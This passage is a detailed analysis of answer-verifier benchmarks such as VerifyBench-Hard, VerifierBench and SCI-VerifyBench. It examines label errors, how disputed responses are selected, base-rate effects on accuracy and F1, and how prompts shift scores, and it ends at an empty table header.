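DeepSeek-V3's verdicts helped choose the responses in VerifierBench, which may have lowered its score there. CompassVerifier also had an advantage on that benchmark, because its training data came from the same pipeline and followed the same labeling conventions. Neither model's verdicts helped choose the responses in VerifyBench-Hard, and different people labeled it. If DeepSeek-V3's role in selection and CompassVerifier's training data fully explained CompassVerifier's lead over DeepSeek-V3, the lead should disappear on VerifyBench-Hard.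 Instead, it shrinks by about 3.5 points, and some of that may be due to other differences between the benchmarks.

Prompts don't explain the remaining eight points either, since the lead on VerifyBench-Hard is almost the same in all three tests. A likelier explanation is that CompassVerifier learned to handle disputed cases, which made up much of its training data. This would be a real skill, but it would matter less on ordinary responses. The high share of incorrect responses in VerifyBench-Hard may also favor the stricter verifier.

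However, the prompt and test settings could explain why CompassVerifier trails DeepSeek-V3 on VerifyBench. Feng and colleagues measured CompassVerifier's accuracy at 96.3%, nearly four points higher than Yan and colleagues did and above DeepSeek-V3's published score. They didn't test DeepSeek-V3, which might also have scored higher under their settings. CompassVerifier's two-point deficit on VerifyBench is therefore less certain than its eight-point lead on the hard set.

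Test settings matter even more on SCI-VerifyBench. Zheng and colleagues reported 86.28% for their own SCI-Verifier-8B and 78.00% for CompassVerifier-32B, a lead of eight points. Their verifier's training data came from the same pipeline as the benchmark. Feng and colleagues measured CompassVerifier-32B at 85.3%, and *AutoVerifier* lists it at 86.24%. Either score would leave SCI-Verifier-8B with almost no lead. A benchmark's builders may have an advantage through their choice of prompt as well as their training data.

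### The hard sets in August 2026

*AutoVerifier* collects results on four benchmarks. The GPT-5.4-Mini and AutoVerifier scores come from the paper's own tests, and the others were previously reported. A dash means the paper lists no score.

| Verifier | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) | SCI-VerifyBench (%) | VerifierBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, benchmarks' own prompts | 96.30 | 90.29 | 86.76 | 90.77 |
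| CoSineVerifier-Label-32B | 95.70 | 90.00 | 86.40 | – |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.60 | 91.90 | 89.70 | – |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.30 | 86.28 | 93.01 |
| AutoVerifier | 96.75 | 92.43 | 89.92 | 93.11 |

GPT-5.4-Mini is the most useful case for the dispute because it is a general model that didn't exist when the builders chose these responses. Its error rate is about 2.6 times as high on VerifyBench-Hard as on VerifyBench. For GPT-4o, in the tests by Yan and colleagues, the ratio was four. The responses that divided the 2025 panel are still harder than ordinary ones for a newer model, though some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. But GPT-5.4-Mini gets about 90% of them right, so most were not hard for every verifier.

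In 2025, gpt-oss-120b, also a general model, scored only eight points lower on the hard set than on VerifyBench.

The specialized verifiers were trained on disputed cases, so their high scores are weaker evidence that the hard sets have become easy for verifiers in general. Feng and colleagues trained theirs on responses that received conflicting verdicts from a panel of CompassVerifier-32B, a small Qwen3 model and Qwen3-32B, which was also on the VerifyBench-Hard panel.

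The hard sets also no longer show which of the top verifiers is the most accurate. On VerifyBench-Hard, CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B's score falls within AutoVerifier's 95% confidence interval of 90.6% to 93.9%. Its scores on VerifyBench and SCI-VerifyBench also fall within AutoVerifier's intervals, as does SCI-Verifier-8B's score on VerifierBench. SCI-VerifyBench leaves the most room for improvement, but it also includes many rewritten answers, so that can't be attributed to selection alone.

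### The case for using disagreements

The main argument for selecting disputed responses is that it makes better use of human labels. When two judges give the same verdict on a response, a label can't show which judge is better, because both are right or both are wrong. Annotators who labeled 1,000 random responses from Feng and colleagues' collection would see only about 56 disputed ones. If they labeled only responses on which the judges disagreed, all 1,000 labels could help compare those judges.

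Models that score almost the same on VerifyBench can score very differently on VerifyBench-Hard. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B are 0.05 points apart on the first and 16 points apart on the second, though Qwen3-32B's place on the panel of judges probably accounts for part of the larger gap.

Such gaps are much larger than the ones a user would see on ordinary responses. For any two verifiers, the exact relationship is:

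gap on all responses = share on which they disagree × gap on those responses

If two verifiers disagree on 6% of responses, and one is right on 70% of these and the other on 30%, their accuracy differs by 40 points on the disputed responses but by only 2.4 points (6% of 40) overall. This calculation works only if the disputed responses are the ones on which these two verifiers disagree. VerifyBench-Hard instead uses responses on which a panel of five judges disagreed, and Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the 1.45 million responses split the panel three to two, so users can't convert its scores into accuracy on all responses.

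Builders could fix much of this by also labeling a random sample of consensus cases and reporting how common such cases are. For example, if 94% of responses are consensus cases, and a verifier correctly judges 99% of those and 80% of the disputed ones, its overall accuracy is 97.9%. The sample would also show how often the panel agreed on a wrong verdict.

### Rebuilding the set with another panel

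The existing benchmarks provide a rough test of whether verifiers' rankings depend on the panel. Twelve verifiers have published scores on VerifyBench, VerifyBench-Hard and VerifierBench. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.93 between VerifyBench-Hard and VerifierBench. VerifyBench's correlation is −0.40 with VerifyBench-Hard and −0.58 with VerifierBench.

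Two groups with different panels arrived at nearly the same ranking, which supports the builders' view that disputed responses are hard for verifiers in general. But the agreement comes largely from the gap between trained verifiers and general models. The six trained verifiers rank in the same order on both sets, while the correlation among the six general models is only about 0.49. Both panels also relied heavily on Qwen models, and both sets contain more incorrect responses than correct ones. Either fact could produce similar rankings even if that view were wrong.

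A direct test would start from the same 1.45 million responses and use five judges from other families, such as GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, phi-4, gpt-oss-20b and a Gemma model. The builders would keep the three-to-two rule, hide the verdicts from the annotators as before, and match the original set's answer types and share of correct responses. They would then run every verifier on both sets with the same prompts.

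If the original responses are hard for verifiers in general, models that were on neither panel should keep roughly the same order, and Qwen3-32B should still trail gpt-oss-120b by a wide margin. If the difficulty comes mostly from the original panel's own weaknesses, its members should rise sharply on the new set while the new panel's members fall. Kohli's results suggest an outcome in between, because judges from different developers share many errors. The test would be stricter if the new panel also included a rule-based verifier or one that runs code. The labeling would cost about as much as it did for the original set. None of the three groups reports running such a test.

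## How many of the remaining errors lie in the labels

AutoVerifier's verdict differs from the human label on about one in 13 of the VerifyBench-Hard responses. In each case the verifier may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or either verdict may be defensible. Benchmark builders have people decide the labels so that every verifier is scored against the same fixed standard. This works well while verifiers make far more mistakes than annotators. For a verifier that scores above 90%, wrong or arguable labels on a few percent of the responses could account for most of its remaining errors.

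### Benchmarks with different conventions

For VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues prompt the verifier to ignore units, the form of an answer and whether it is an approximation. Liu and colleagues' rules for VerifierBench are stricter. They reject an unsimplified expression when the question asks for simplification, and they reject a number with more decimal places than the reference if it rounds to a different value.

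Suppose a question asks for √72 in simplest form, the reference is 6√2, and a response ends with 3√8, which equals 6√2 because √8 is 2√2. The response is correct under VerifyBench's prompt, since only its form differs, but incorrect under VerifierBench's rules, since 3√8 simplifies further. Both policies are reasonable, because a teacher marking an exercise on roots would reject 3√8, while an engineer who only needs the number would accept it. But a verifier that follows one policy will be marked wrong on such responses in a benchmark labeled under the other.

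Rounding causes similar conflicts. If the reference is 3.14 and the response gives 3.1461, VerifierBench's rule rejects the response because 3.1461 rounds to 3.15. VerifyBench's prompt would probably accept the response as an approximation, and the DeepSeek-V3 prompt with the 1% tolerance probably would too, since the error is 0.2%.

The looser instruction to "ignore units" can lead a judge to accept wrong answers. VerifierBench accepts 5,000 m for 5 km because the values agree after conversion, but a judge that takes the instruction literally could also accept 5 m.

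Yan and colleagues gave judges the prompt, but their annotators may have used more judgment than its wording suggests. Some labels may therefore conflict with the prompt, and a verifier that follows the prompt would be marked wrong on those items.

### Learning conventions from labeled examples

*AutoVerifier* starts from the idea that annotators apply assumptions not stated in the question or the reference. A verifier given only 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, for example, can't tell whether the question calls for an exact value. The paper calls these assumptions inductive biases, a machine-learning term for whatever makes a learner prefer one answer when the data allow several. Liu and colleagues excluded numerical questions with no clear tolerance from VerifierBench, whereas *AutoVerifier* tries to infer the missing standard from labels.

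Its developers assembled 5,000 labeled examples from four public sources and some cases they constructed. They ran the current verifier on the examples and kept those where its verdict differed from the label. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then grouped recurring errors and wrote a "rule card" for each group. Each card states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to return no verdict, with examples and counterexamples.

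A card becomes code if its comparison is exact enough, and otherwise becomes advice in the model's prompt. The developers accepted new code only if a run over the whole pool produced no new wrong verdicts. After ten rounds, the code covered 2,109 of the 5,000 examples. The developers froze the rules before testing them on the benchmarks.

Under one rule, "6.79" matches "6.79 Nm" only if the question asks for the torque in newton meters. Another rule preserves capitals in identifiers where they carry meaning, such as genotypes. It came from a question about corn genetics in which the reference was AaCCRr and the response was AaCCrr. A checker that converts both answers to lowercase would wrongly match them.

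The results only partly support the argument. Rewriting the prompt with the learned advice raised average accuracy on the four benchmarks by 0.26 points. Adding the code raised it by another 1.76 points and corrected 149 of the prompted model's errors. Of these, 38 involved invalid or self-contradictory responses, and 22 involved numbers and units, where unstated tolerances matter most. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more reliable comparison rather than from learning what annotators did not state.

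The code also provides some evidence that many labels are sound. It decided 2,665 of the 8,295 benchmark responses, and every verdict matched the label. The rules came from other datasets, so this wouldn't happen if annotators had labeled routine cases carelessly. But a rule that sometimes contradicts the labels fails the acceptance test, so the method favors conventions that people apply consistently and leaves the arguable cases to the model.

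### The review of 80 disagreements

AutoVerifier's developers reviewed 80 of the 585 responses on which the final verifier and the benchmark label disagreed, 20 from each benchmark. They first excluded the responses that the code had decided, which removed no disagreements because none of those verdicts contradicted a label.

The reviewers saw the question, the reference, the response, the label and the verifier's verdict, but not the history of the rules. Another member of the team checked each decision and recorded a reason. They classed 27 cases as true verifier errors. The other 53 had an ambiguous or underspecified reference, more than one valid answer, or a likely mistake in the label or the reference.

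The reviewers found a problem with the benchmark item in 66% of the cases. The share of wrong labels may be lower, because an ambiguous item may have no single right label. The last column of the table shows how many items would be doubtful if the 66% share applied to every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Responses tested | Disagreements with the label | Error rate (%) | Doubtful items at a 66% share (% of the benchmark) |
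|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 2,000 | 65 | 3.25 | 2.2 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 978 | 74 | 7.57 | 5.0 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 2,500 | 252 | 10.08 | 6.7 |
| VerifierBench | 2,817 | 194 | 6.89 | 4.6 |

For VerifyBench-Hard, the estimate is 7.57% × 53/80, or about 5% (49 responses). Sampling error alone makes this uncertain. If 13 of the 20 reviewed cases from the hard set were doubtful, the 95% confidence interval for the doubtful share would be about 43% to 82%, which would put the estimate for the whole set between 3.3% and 6.2%.

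The review may have pushed the estimate up, because the reviewers were judging their own system and could see both its verdict and the label. They had a reason to call arguable cases ambiguous rather than count them against the verifier. Outside reviewers who saw neither the verdict nor the label might have found more than 27 verifier errors.

Reviewing only disagreements makes the estimate too low. When an item is ambiguous, the verifier and the annotator may pick the same side by chance, and the review then misses it. If they pick the same side half the time, 49 doubtful disagreements would imply another 49 doubtful items among the agreements, for a total of about 10% of the hard set. The review also misses wrong labels when the verifier makes the same error.

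The hard set has 1,000 responses, but AutoVerifier's results cover 978, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Overlap with the construction pool is an unlikely reason, because the developers removed overlapping examples from the pool, not from the benchmarks. The smaller set wasn't used only to test AutoVerifier, since the paper's exact-match score of 70.76% fits 692 correct out of 978 and is impossible with 1,000 responses. Including the missing 22 would hardly change the estimated error rate, which would be between 7.4%, if AutoVerifier judged them all correctly, and 9.6%, if it judged them all wrongly.

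The 49 doubtful items make up only 5% of the benchmark, but they matter more when verifiers' scores are close. They could explain at most 18% of the 274 errors GPT-4o made on VerifyBench-Hard in the original tests. But AutoVerifier leads the next-best verifier by only 0.53 points, or about five responses, so labeling the 49 items under a different convention could easily reverse their order.

### Why disputed responses include more ambiguous ones

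Judges are more likely to disagree on an ambiguous response than on a clear one, so keeping only the responses they disagree on raises the share that are ambiguous. Suppose 1% of 100,000 responses are ambiguous, and a panel disagrees on 40% of those and 2% of the clear ones. The panel then disagrees on 2,380 responses, of which 400, or about 17%, are ambiguous.

| | In the pool | Split the panel |
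|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous responses | 1,000 | 400 |
| Clear responses | 99,000 | 1,980 |
| Ambiguous share | 1% | 17% |

The general relationship is:

share after selection = share in the pool × (proportion of ambiguous responses kept ÷ proportion of all responses kept)

Here it gives 1% × (40% ÷ 2.38%), or about 17%. These figures are invented and describe the set before people label or discard anything.

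Better judges make the problem worse unless they also learn the annotators' conventions. If the panel improves until it splits on only 0.5% of the clear responses but still splits on 40% of the ambiguous ones, the selected set contains 400 ambiguous responses and 495 clear ones, so 45% of it is ambiguous. A new hard set built with stronger judges may therefore be harder mainly because more of its questions have no settled answer.

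No one has published a measurement of this effect for a reference-based verifier benchmark. The closest evidence comes from two other tasks, checking statements against documents and classifying images.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. In each item, a model decides whether a document supports a statement. Four language models judged every item, and the researchers kept the roughly 40% on which at least one verdict contradicted the human label. Three model judges then assessed the reasoning behind those verdicts. If all three found the reasoning complete, coherent and faithful, the item went to human review.

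This left 344 items. Five of the researchers reviewed them, with two people on each item. They found that 117 items had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were errors by the models. Label problems thus affected 80% of the reviewed items and at least 16% of the whole collection. The second figure could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 1,405 items. The filter was also more targeted than the one for VerifyBench-Hard, since it selected items where a well-argued verdict contradicted the label, rather than items on which judges disagreed.

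Removing the ambiguous items and correcting the wrong labels changed some rankings. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth among nine models, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck scored highest on the ambiguous items when Seo and colleagues used the original labels, so those labels had helped its ranking. About a tenth of the ambiguous items involved numerical precision, such as whether "1000" fairly represents "1000.3", which is similar to the rounding problem in answer verification.

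The evidence from images is larger and more precise. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and researchers have twice relabeled its 50,000 validation images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the newer relabeling to test what happens when builders keep the images that classifiers get wrong. Across all the images, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among the images that one common classifier missed, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers missed, not counting a few whose relabeling was uncertain.

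These figures imply that about 21% of the wrongly labeled images remained after the strictest filter, compared with 1.7% of the correctly labeled ones, a ratio of about 12 to one. In the invented example, the ratio was 20 to one. A builder would want pictures of a single, correctly labeled object in which no classifier named anything that was present, but only 11% of the images that all the classifiers missed were of this kind.

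Guo also found that one published benchmark, ImageNet-A, had no measurable excess of label errors. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong and that people then selected as clear images of a single object. In a blind check of the released set, 10% of the labels were wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which was no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%. The human selection is one likely reason. ImageNet-A's filter also let the classifier choose among only 200 classes, and replaying that filter on ImageNet raised the share of wrong labels much less than the usual pattern predicts.

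The fact-checking items and the photographs in these studies already had labels when the models judged them, so a mistaken label looked like a model failure. For VerifyBench-Hard, by contrast, Yan and colleagues selected disputed responses before anyone had labeled them. Their filter could therefore pick out ambiguous questions and faulty references, but not annotation slips, which hadn't happened yet. Slips may still be more common among the selected responses if cases that confuse model judges also confuse people.

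SCI-VerifyBench is closer to the image benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues favored items on which the experts had disagreed with the models, so a mistaken expert label could make an item more likely to be included, though their unanimity rule should have removed many such mistakes. AutoVerifier's error rate is highest on this benchmark. Remaining label mistakes and the many rewritten answers are equally plausible causes.

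### Wrong labels and wrong references

A label can be wrong even if the reference is right, for instance when an annotator overlooks that two formulas are equal. If the reference is wrong, the right label depends on what the benchmark tests. Suppose the answer to a question is 12 but the reference is 21. A response of 12 should be labeled "incorrect" if the benchmark tests whether responses match the reference, but "correct" if it tests whether they solve the problem.

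A verifier that only compares answers would mark 12 incorrect, which matches the label. A stronger model that solves the problem itself might accept 12 and lose a point, even though 12 is correct. Wrong references could therefore lower the scores of capable models more than those of weak ones. To prevent this, VerifierBench's prompt instructs judges not to question the reference. The same response could earn a reward in one training run and none in another, depending on whether the verifier follows this instruction.

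The suites handle faulty references differently. VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard take their references from existing sources and have only two labels, so a builder who finds a faulty reference has to drop the item or give it one of those labels. VerifierBench's "invalid" label works well for a reference that breaks off or answers only two of three questions. A complete but wrong reference looks like a correct one, so an annotator has to solve the problem to find it, and few could do that for the questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

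VerifyBench (AAAI) protects most directly against wrong references by having experts check every one, though the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues showed that experts can write faulty items too. Wrong references don't affect Xin's audit, which pairs references with equivalent rewrites. The verifier should accept such a pair even if the reference is wrong, because the two still match.

*AutoVerifier* puts mistakes in labels and references in one category, so builders can't tell from its count of 53 whether to spend more on annotators or on checking their sources. A new annotator who compares the same two answers can correct a wrong label, but will probably repeat a label that follows a wrong reference.

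### How far annotation can protect the labels

The builders can reasonably reply that their labels should be much better than those of a single hurried annotator, because they used double annotation and meta-annotators and excluded unclear items.

Double annotation is good at catching careless mistakes. If two annotators each independently mislabel 3% of clear responses, both will be wrong on fewer than one in 1,000. A second annotator helps less when both follow the same mistaken instruction, lack the same knowledge or trust the same wrong reference.

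A meta-annotator gives every disputed response a label, even when the question is ambiguous. In the example with 3√8, one annotator might accept the answer because it is mathematically correct, while the other rejects it because the question says to simplify. The meta-annotator then has to choose a convention. If the guidelines state one, the labels can be consistent. Otherwise the choice may vary from one response to the next, and even a verifier that makes no errors in the subject can't predict it. The finished dataset doesn't show that the two annotators disagreed.

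Discarding responses on which people disagree addresses ambiguity more directly, but some ambiguous responses will remain because the annotators happen to agree. In the earlier example, the panel selected 400 ambiguous and 1,980 clear responses. If two annotators in effect guess on the ambiguous ones, they will agree on about 200. If they agree on 95% of the clear ones, 1,881 remain. The ambiguous share then falls from 17% to just under 10%. Requiring a third annotator to agree as well would reduce it to about 5%.

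Discarding every item that annotators disagree on would make the labels cleaner, but it would also make the benchmark easier. Some responses are hard for people to judge because they need careful reading, not because the question is unclear, and these are useful tests of a verifier. Builders can keep some of them by asking annotators whether the question is ambiguous as well as whether the response is correct, as Seo and colleagues did. In the first round, their annotators reached the same result on only 52.4% of the items. The researchers then reviewed 171 cases to separate annotation mistakes from real ambiguity, and corrected the answers where necessary.

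### What would settle the question

The easiest evidence to obtain is already in the builders' records. For each answer type, they could publish how often the first two annotators agreed before anyone settled the disputes. If two independent annotators agreed on 98% of VerifyBench-Hard, a 5% share of doubtful items would look too high, unless both had followed the same convention or the same faulty references. If they agreed on 80%, the final labels would depend heavily on the meta-annotators. Li and colleagues' agreement figure for VerifyBench (AAAI) suggests that disagreement is not rare even among specialists, but the responses in that benchmark weren't selected for being disputed.

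Agreement rates can't reveal mistakes that both annotators made, so new annotators would also have to relabel the responses without seeing the original label or any verifier's verdict. They would follow written rules on simplification, rounding and units, and could mark an item as ambiguous or its reference as wrong. For difficult subjects, an expert would solve each question before seeing the reference.

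The sample must include responses on which verifiers agree with the label, or it would miss errors that verifiers and annotators share. A random sample of 300 responses would give only a rough estimate. If 15 of the labels (5%) were doubtful, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 8%. Relabeling all 1,000 responses in the hard set twice would take about 133 hours at four minutes per judgment, the average time in the fact-checking study. Comparing two short answers should often be faster.

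The builders could then publish each verifier's score on all the responses and on those that the new annotators found clear. They should not choose which items to drop based on one verifier's errors. Removing the estimated 49 doubtful disagreements from AutoVerifier's results would raise its score on the hard set from 92.4% to 97.3%, but would keep every doubtful item on which AutoVerifier happened to match the label. Another verifier that gave different verdicts on those items would not get the same increase.

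Correcting the labels could have little effect on rankings. ImageNet-Hard is another set of images that a classifier failed on, and 32% of its images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo rescored models on those images with corrected answers, the best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. But in the fact-checking study, the corrections raised every model's score by at least seven points and moved MiniCheck three places.

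For the ambiguous items, builders could publish two labels, one that requires the requested form and precision and one that accepts any equivalent value. The response 3√8 would be incorrect under the first and correct under the second. Comparing a verifier's scores under the two labels would show how much of its error comes from the choice of convention. Developers could use the score that fits their purpose, such as the strict one for a model that teaches algebra.

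## How class balance, invalid responses and prompts move the score

Doubtful labels can move a verifier's score on VerifyBench-Hard by a few points. The share of correct responses in a benchmark, how invalid responses are scored and the wording of the prompt can each move the same verifier's score by 10 points or more.

### Two verifiers at three base rates

A verifier's accuracy depends on how often it is right about correct and incorrect responses, and on how common each kind is. If *p* is the base rate, then:

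accuracy = *p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × true-negative rate

Correct responses make up 50% of VerifyBench, 38.8% of VerifierBench if invalid responses count as incorrect, and 29.1% of VerifyBench-Hard, where most of the disputed responses were wrong.

Suppose a hypothetical strict verifier accepts 35% of correct responses and rejects 99% of incorrect ones, while a lenient one accepts 98% of correct responses and rejects 75% of incorrect ones. On VerifyBench-Hard, where 29.1% of responses are correct and 70.9% are incorrect, the strict verifier would score 0.291 × 35% + 0.709 × 99%, or 80.4%.

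| | VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (%) | 50.0 | 38.8 | 29.1 |
| Strict verifier, accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 74.2 | 80.4 |
| Lenient verifier, accuracy (%) | 86.5 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Gap in accuracy (points) | 19.5 | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| Strict verifier, F1 (%) | 51.5 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Lenient verifier, F1 (%) | 87.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

The lenient verifier's lead shrinks from almost 20 points to about one, though neither verifier has changed. If the base rate fell below 27.6%, the strict verifier would lead. For training, Gupta and Joshi use a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. By that measure, the lenient verifier gives more than twice as strong a signal (0.73 against 0.34).

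The more a verifier's two rates differ, the more its accuracy depends on the base rate. Class balance therefore has little effect on the score of a verifier that is accurate on both correct and incorrect responses. Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% on VerifyBench, so its two rates there average 95.8% and can differ by at most 8.4 points. With the same two rates on VerifyBench-Hard, the lower base rate would have lowered its score by at most 1.8 points. Its score fell by 24 points, so nearly all of the drop has some other cause.

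### Why rule-based verifiers do well on the hard set

Base rates explain two odd results that *AutoVerifier* lists for rule-based verifiers. Math-Verify scores nine points higher on VerifyBench-Hard than on VerifyBench, and exact match, which accepts a response only if its text is identical to the reference, scores 20 points higher.

| Accuracy (%) | VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
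|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.55 | 61.52 | 70.76 | 46.68 |
| Math-Verify | 66.95 | 59.92 | 76.00 | 60.32 |
| Rejecting everything | 50.0 | 61.2 | 70.9 | – |

Exact match scores almost the same as a verifier that rejects everything, with 11 more correct verdicts on VerifyBench's 2,000 responses and eight more on VerifierBench's 2,817. On VerifyBench's hard set, the exact match score covers 978 of the 1,000 responses, so rejecting everything could score anywhere from 70.2% to 72.5% on those 978, depending on which 22 are missing. If exact match also accepts almost nothing on SCI-VerifyBench, about 53% of the responses there are correct.

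Each correct response that a verifier accepts puts it one verdict ahead of rejecting everything, and each incorrect one that it accepts puts it one behind. So:

accuracy − accuracy of rejecting everything = (correct accepted − incorrect accepted) ÷ (number of responses)

On VerifyBench, Math-Verify accepted 339 more correct responses than incorrect ones. On VerifyBench-Hard, which is half the size, the difference was only 51. If it rejected 99% of the incorrect responses in both sets, it accepted about 35% of the correct ones in VerifyBench and 20% in VerifyBench-Hard. Math-Verify was probably worse at recognizing correct responses on VerifyBench-Hard, even though it scored higher there.

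On VerifierBench, Math-Verify scored below the baseline because it accepted 37 more incorrect or invalid responses than correct ones. It must therefore have accepted at least 2% of the incorrect and invalid responses. Even this small share shows that the near-perfect precision of rule-based checkers on mathematics doesn't carry over to a benchmark that also includes word lists, logic puzzles and garbled output.

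Many judges also score below the baseline. On VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues report scores below the 70.9% baseline for Llama-4-Scout, Llama-3.3-70B, phi-4, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-8B scored exactly 70.9%, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o scored less than two points above it. On VerifierBench, if every response counts equally, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B score between 56% and 59%, below the 61.2% for rejecting everything. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores almost the same as that baseline.

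A judge that scores below the reject-everything baseline can still be useful. A judge that accepted every correct response in VerifyBench-Hard and 45% of the incorrect ones would score 68.1%, almost three points below the baseline, because it would accept more incorrect responses (319) than correct ones (291). Its verdicts would still help tell correct responses from incorrect ones, whereas a training run can't learn anything from a verifier that rejects everything.

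### Balanced sets and natural proportions

On a balanced set such as VerifyBench, accuracy is the unweighted average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, so readers can tell that 67% is a poor score without knowing the base rate.

Balancing the classes also makes the measured rates more precise. VerifyBench-Hard has 291 correct responses, so a true-positive rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of nearly five percentage points either way. With the 1,000 correct responses in VerifyBench, the interval is about half as wide. A benchmark with few correct responses measures false rejections least precisely, and these are the errors that rule-based verifiers make most often.

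The argument for natural proportions is that they give the error rate a user will see. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are wrong. A verifier that accepts every correct response and 10% of wrong ones would have 95% accuracy on a balanced set, but nearly half of the responses it accepts from this model would be wrong.

However, the proportions in all three benchmarks reflect how the builders selected responses, rather than the mix a particular user would naturally see. Proportions also change during training. Suppose a model gets 20% of its training questions right at first and 70% later. The strict verifier's accuracy would fall from 86% to 54%, and the lenient verifier's would rise from 80% to 91%, even though neither verifier's error rates had changed.

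Publishing both error rates would largely settle this choice, because anyone could put their own base rate into the formula. This works only if the error rates stay the same on the new responses, and Math-Verify's results show that they may not.

### What F1 adds and what it hides

Liu and colleagues emphasize F1 more than accuracy for VerifierBench, partly because F1 accounts for label balance. A verifier that rejects most responses tends to score lower on F1 than on accuracy. On the benchmark's 900 mathematics responses, for example, GPT-4.1 has an accuracy of 66.6% but an F1 of 42.0%.

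The two figures imply that GPT-4.1 rightly accepted about 109 responses, rightly rejected about 490 and misjudged about 301. The number of correct mathematics responses isn't published, but it must be at least about 301, the number CompassVerifier-32B rightly accepted, and at most about 410, the total if all of GPT-4.1's errors were false rejections. GPT-4.1 therefore recognized only 27% to 36% of the correct responses. Rejecting every response would have scored between 54% and 67%, so GPT-4.1 may have been no more accurate than a verifier that did so.

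F1 is lenient toward a different kind of bad verifier. A verifier that rejects everything gets an F1 of zero, but one that accepts everything gets:

F1 = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

A verifier that accepts every response would have an F1 of 66.7% on VerifyBench, 55.9% on VerifierBench and 45.1% on VerifyBench-Hard. On VerifierBench, Qwen2.5-72B averages 53.9% and Qwen3-8B averages 56.4%, so by this measure neither is clearly better than accepting everything. The comparison is approximate because the models' averages give each domain equal weight.

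On the same mathematics responses, Qwen3-30B-A3B has an accuracy of 59.7%, seven points below GPT-4.1, but an F1 of 62.4%, 20 points above it. Qwen3-30B-A3B rightly accepted about 301 responses and wrongly accepted between 255 and 363. If it assigned rewards in training, about half of them would go to wrong answers. GPT-4.1 would reward far fewer wrong answers but would miss most of the right ones. Accuracy and F1 don't show which kind of error causes the differences between the two models.

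The choice of measure also affects the public ranking. Liu and colleagues' leaderboard ranks verifiers by F1, which puts GPT-4.1 seventh, behind DeepSeek-V3 and two xVerify models. Ranking by accuracy would put it fourth, ahead of all three and just behind the CompassVerifier models.

F1 also changes with the base rate, but differently from accuracy. In the worked example, the strict verifier's F1 stays near 51% on all three benchmarks. The lenient verifier's F1 falls from 87.9% to 75.7% because the verifier accepts a quarter of incorrect responses, which are more common in the hard set. The two verifiers' F1 scores still differ by 25 points on the hard set, where their accuracies are almost equal.

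### Scoring invalid responses

VerifierBench has three-label results as well as its main two-label results. Two labels are enough for reward, since truncated and wrong responses should both get zero. The third label supports Liu and colleagues' aim of not mistaking a truncated response for bad reasoning, a distinction that matters mainly to people who develop and compare models.

| Verifier | Two-label accuracy (%) | Three-label accuracy (%) | Three-label macro-F1 (%) |
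|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.7 | 59.4 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 67.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 74.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 89.4 | 88.3 |

Qwen3-32B scores 11 points lower with three labels than with two, while CompassVerifier-32B scores just over one point lower. GPT-4.1 leads DeepSeek-V3 by two points with two labels. With three labels, the two models tie on accuracy, but GPT-4.1 leads by seven points on macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the invalid label counts for a third of the result even though only 7% of responses are invalid.

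Liu and colleagues found that general models often fail to detect truncated or repetitive responses. But missed invalid responses can't account for all of GPT-4o's loss. The loss, weighted by the number of responses in each domain, is about 244 responses, and only 199 responses in the benchmark are invalid. If both scores come from the same verdicts, GPT-4o must also have labeled at least 45 incorrect responses as invalid. The same calculation gives at least 112 for Qwen3-32B.

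The two-label and three-label scores can't come from exactly the same verdicts, because CompassVerifier-3B scores 0.8 points higher in science with three labels than with two. Merging two labels can only turn errors into matches, so it could never lower a score computed from the same verdicts. The difference is about three responses, too few to undermine the estimates for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

Counting invalid responses as incorrect also helps verifiers that reject a lot. If invalid responses were removed, the share of correct responses would rise from 38.8% to 41.7%, and a verifier that rejects everything would score 58.3% instead of 61.2%. When an item is invalid because its question or reference is faulty, the benchmark marks a verifier wrong for accepting a response that matches the reference.

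### How the prompt changes the errors

Liu and colleagues tested several verifiers on VerifyBench-Hard, using both each verifier's usual prompt and VerifyBench's own. For the general models and CompassVerifier, the usual prompt was the one from VerifierBench. Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with its usual prompt and 63.0% with VerifyBench's, a drop of 15.5 points on the same responses and labels. The lower score is close to the 62.4% that Yan and colleagues reported for the model.

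The error counts below follow from the published accuracy and F1, assuming that the test used all 291 correct and 709 incorrect responses.

| Verifier | Prompt | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Correct responses rejected | Incorrect responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
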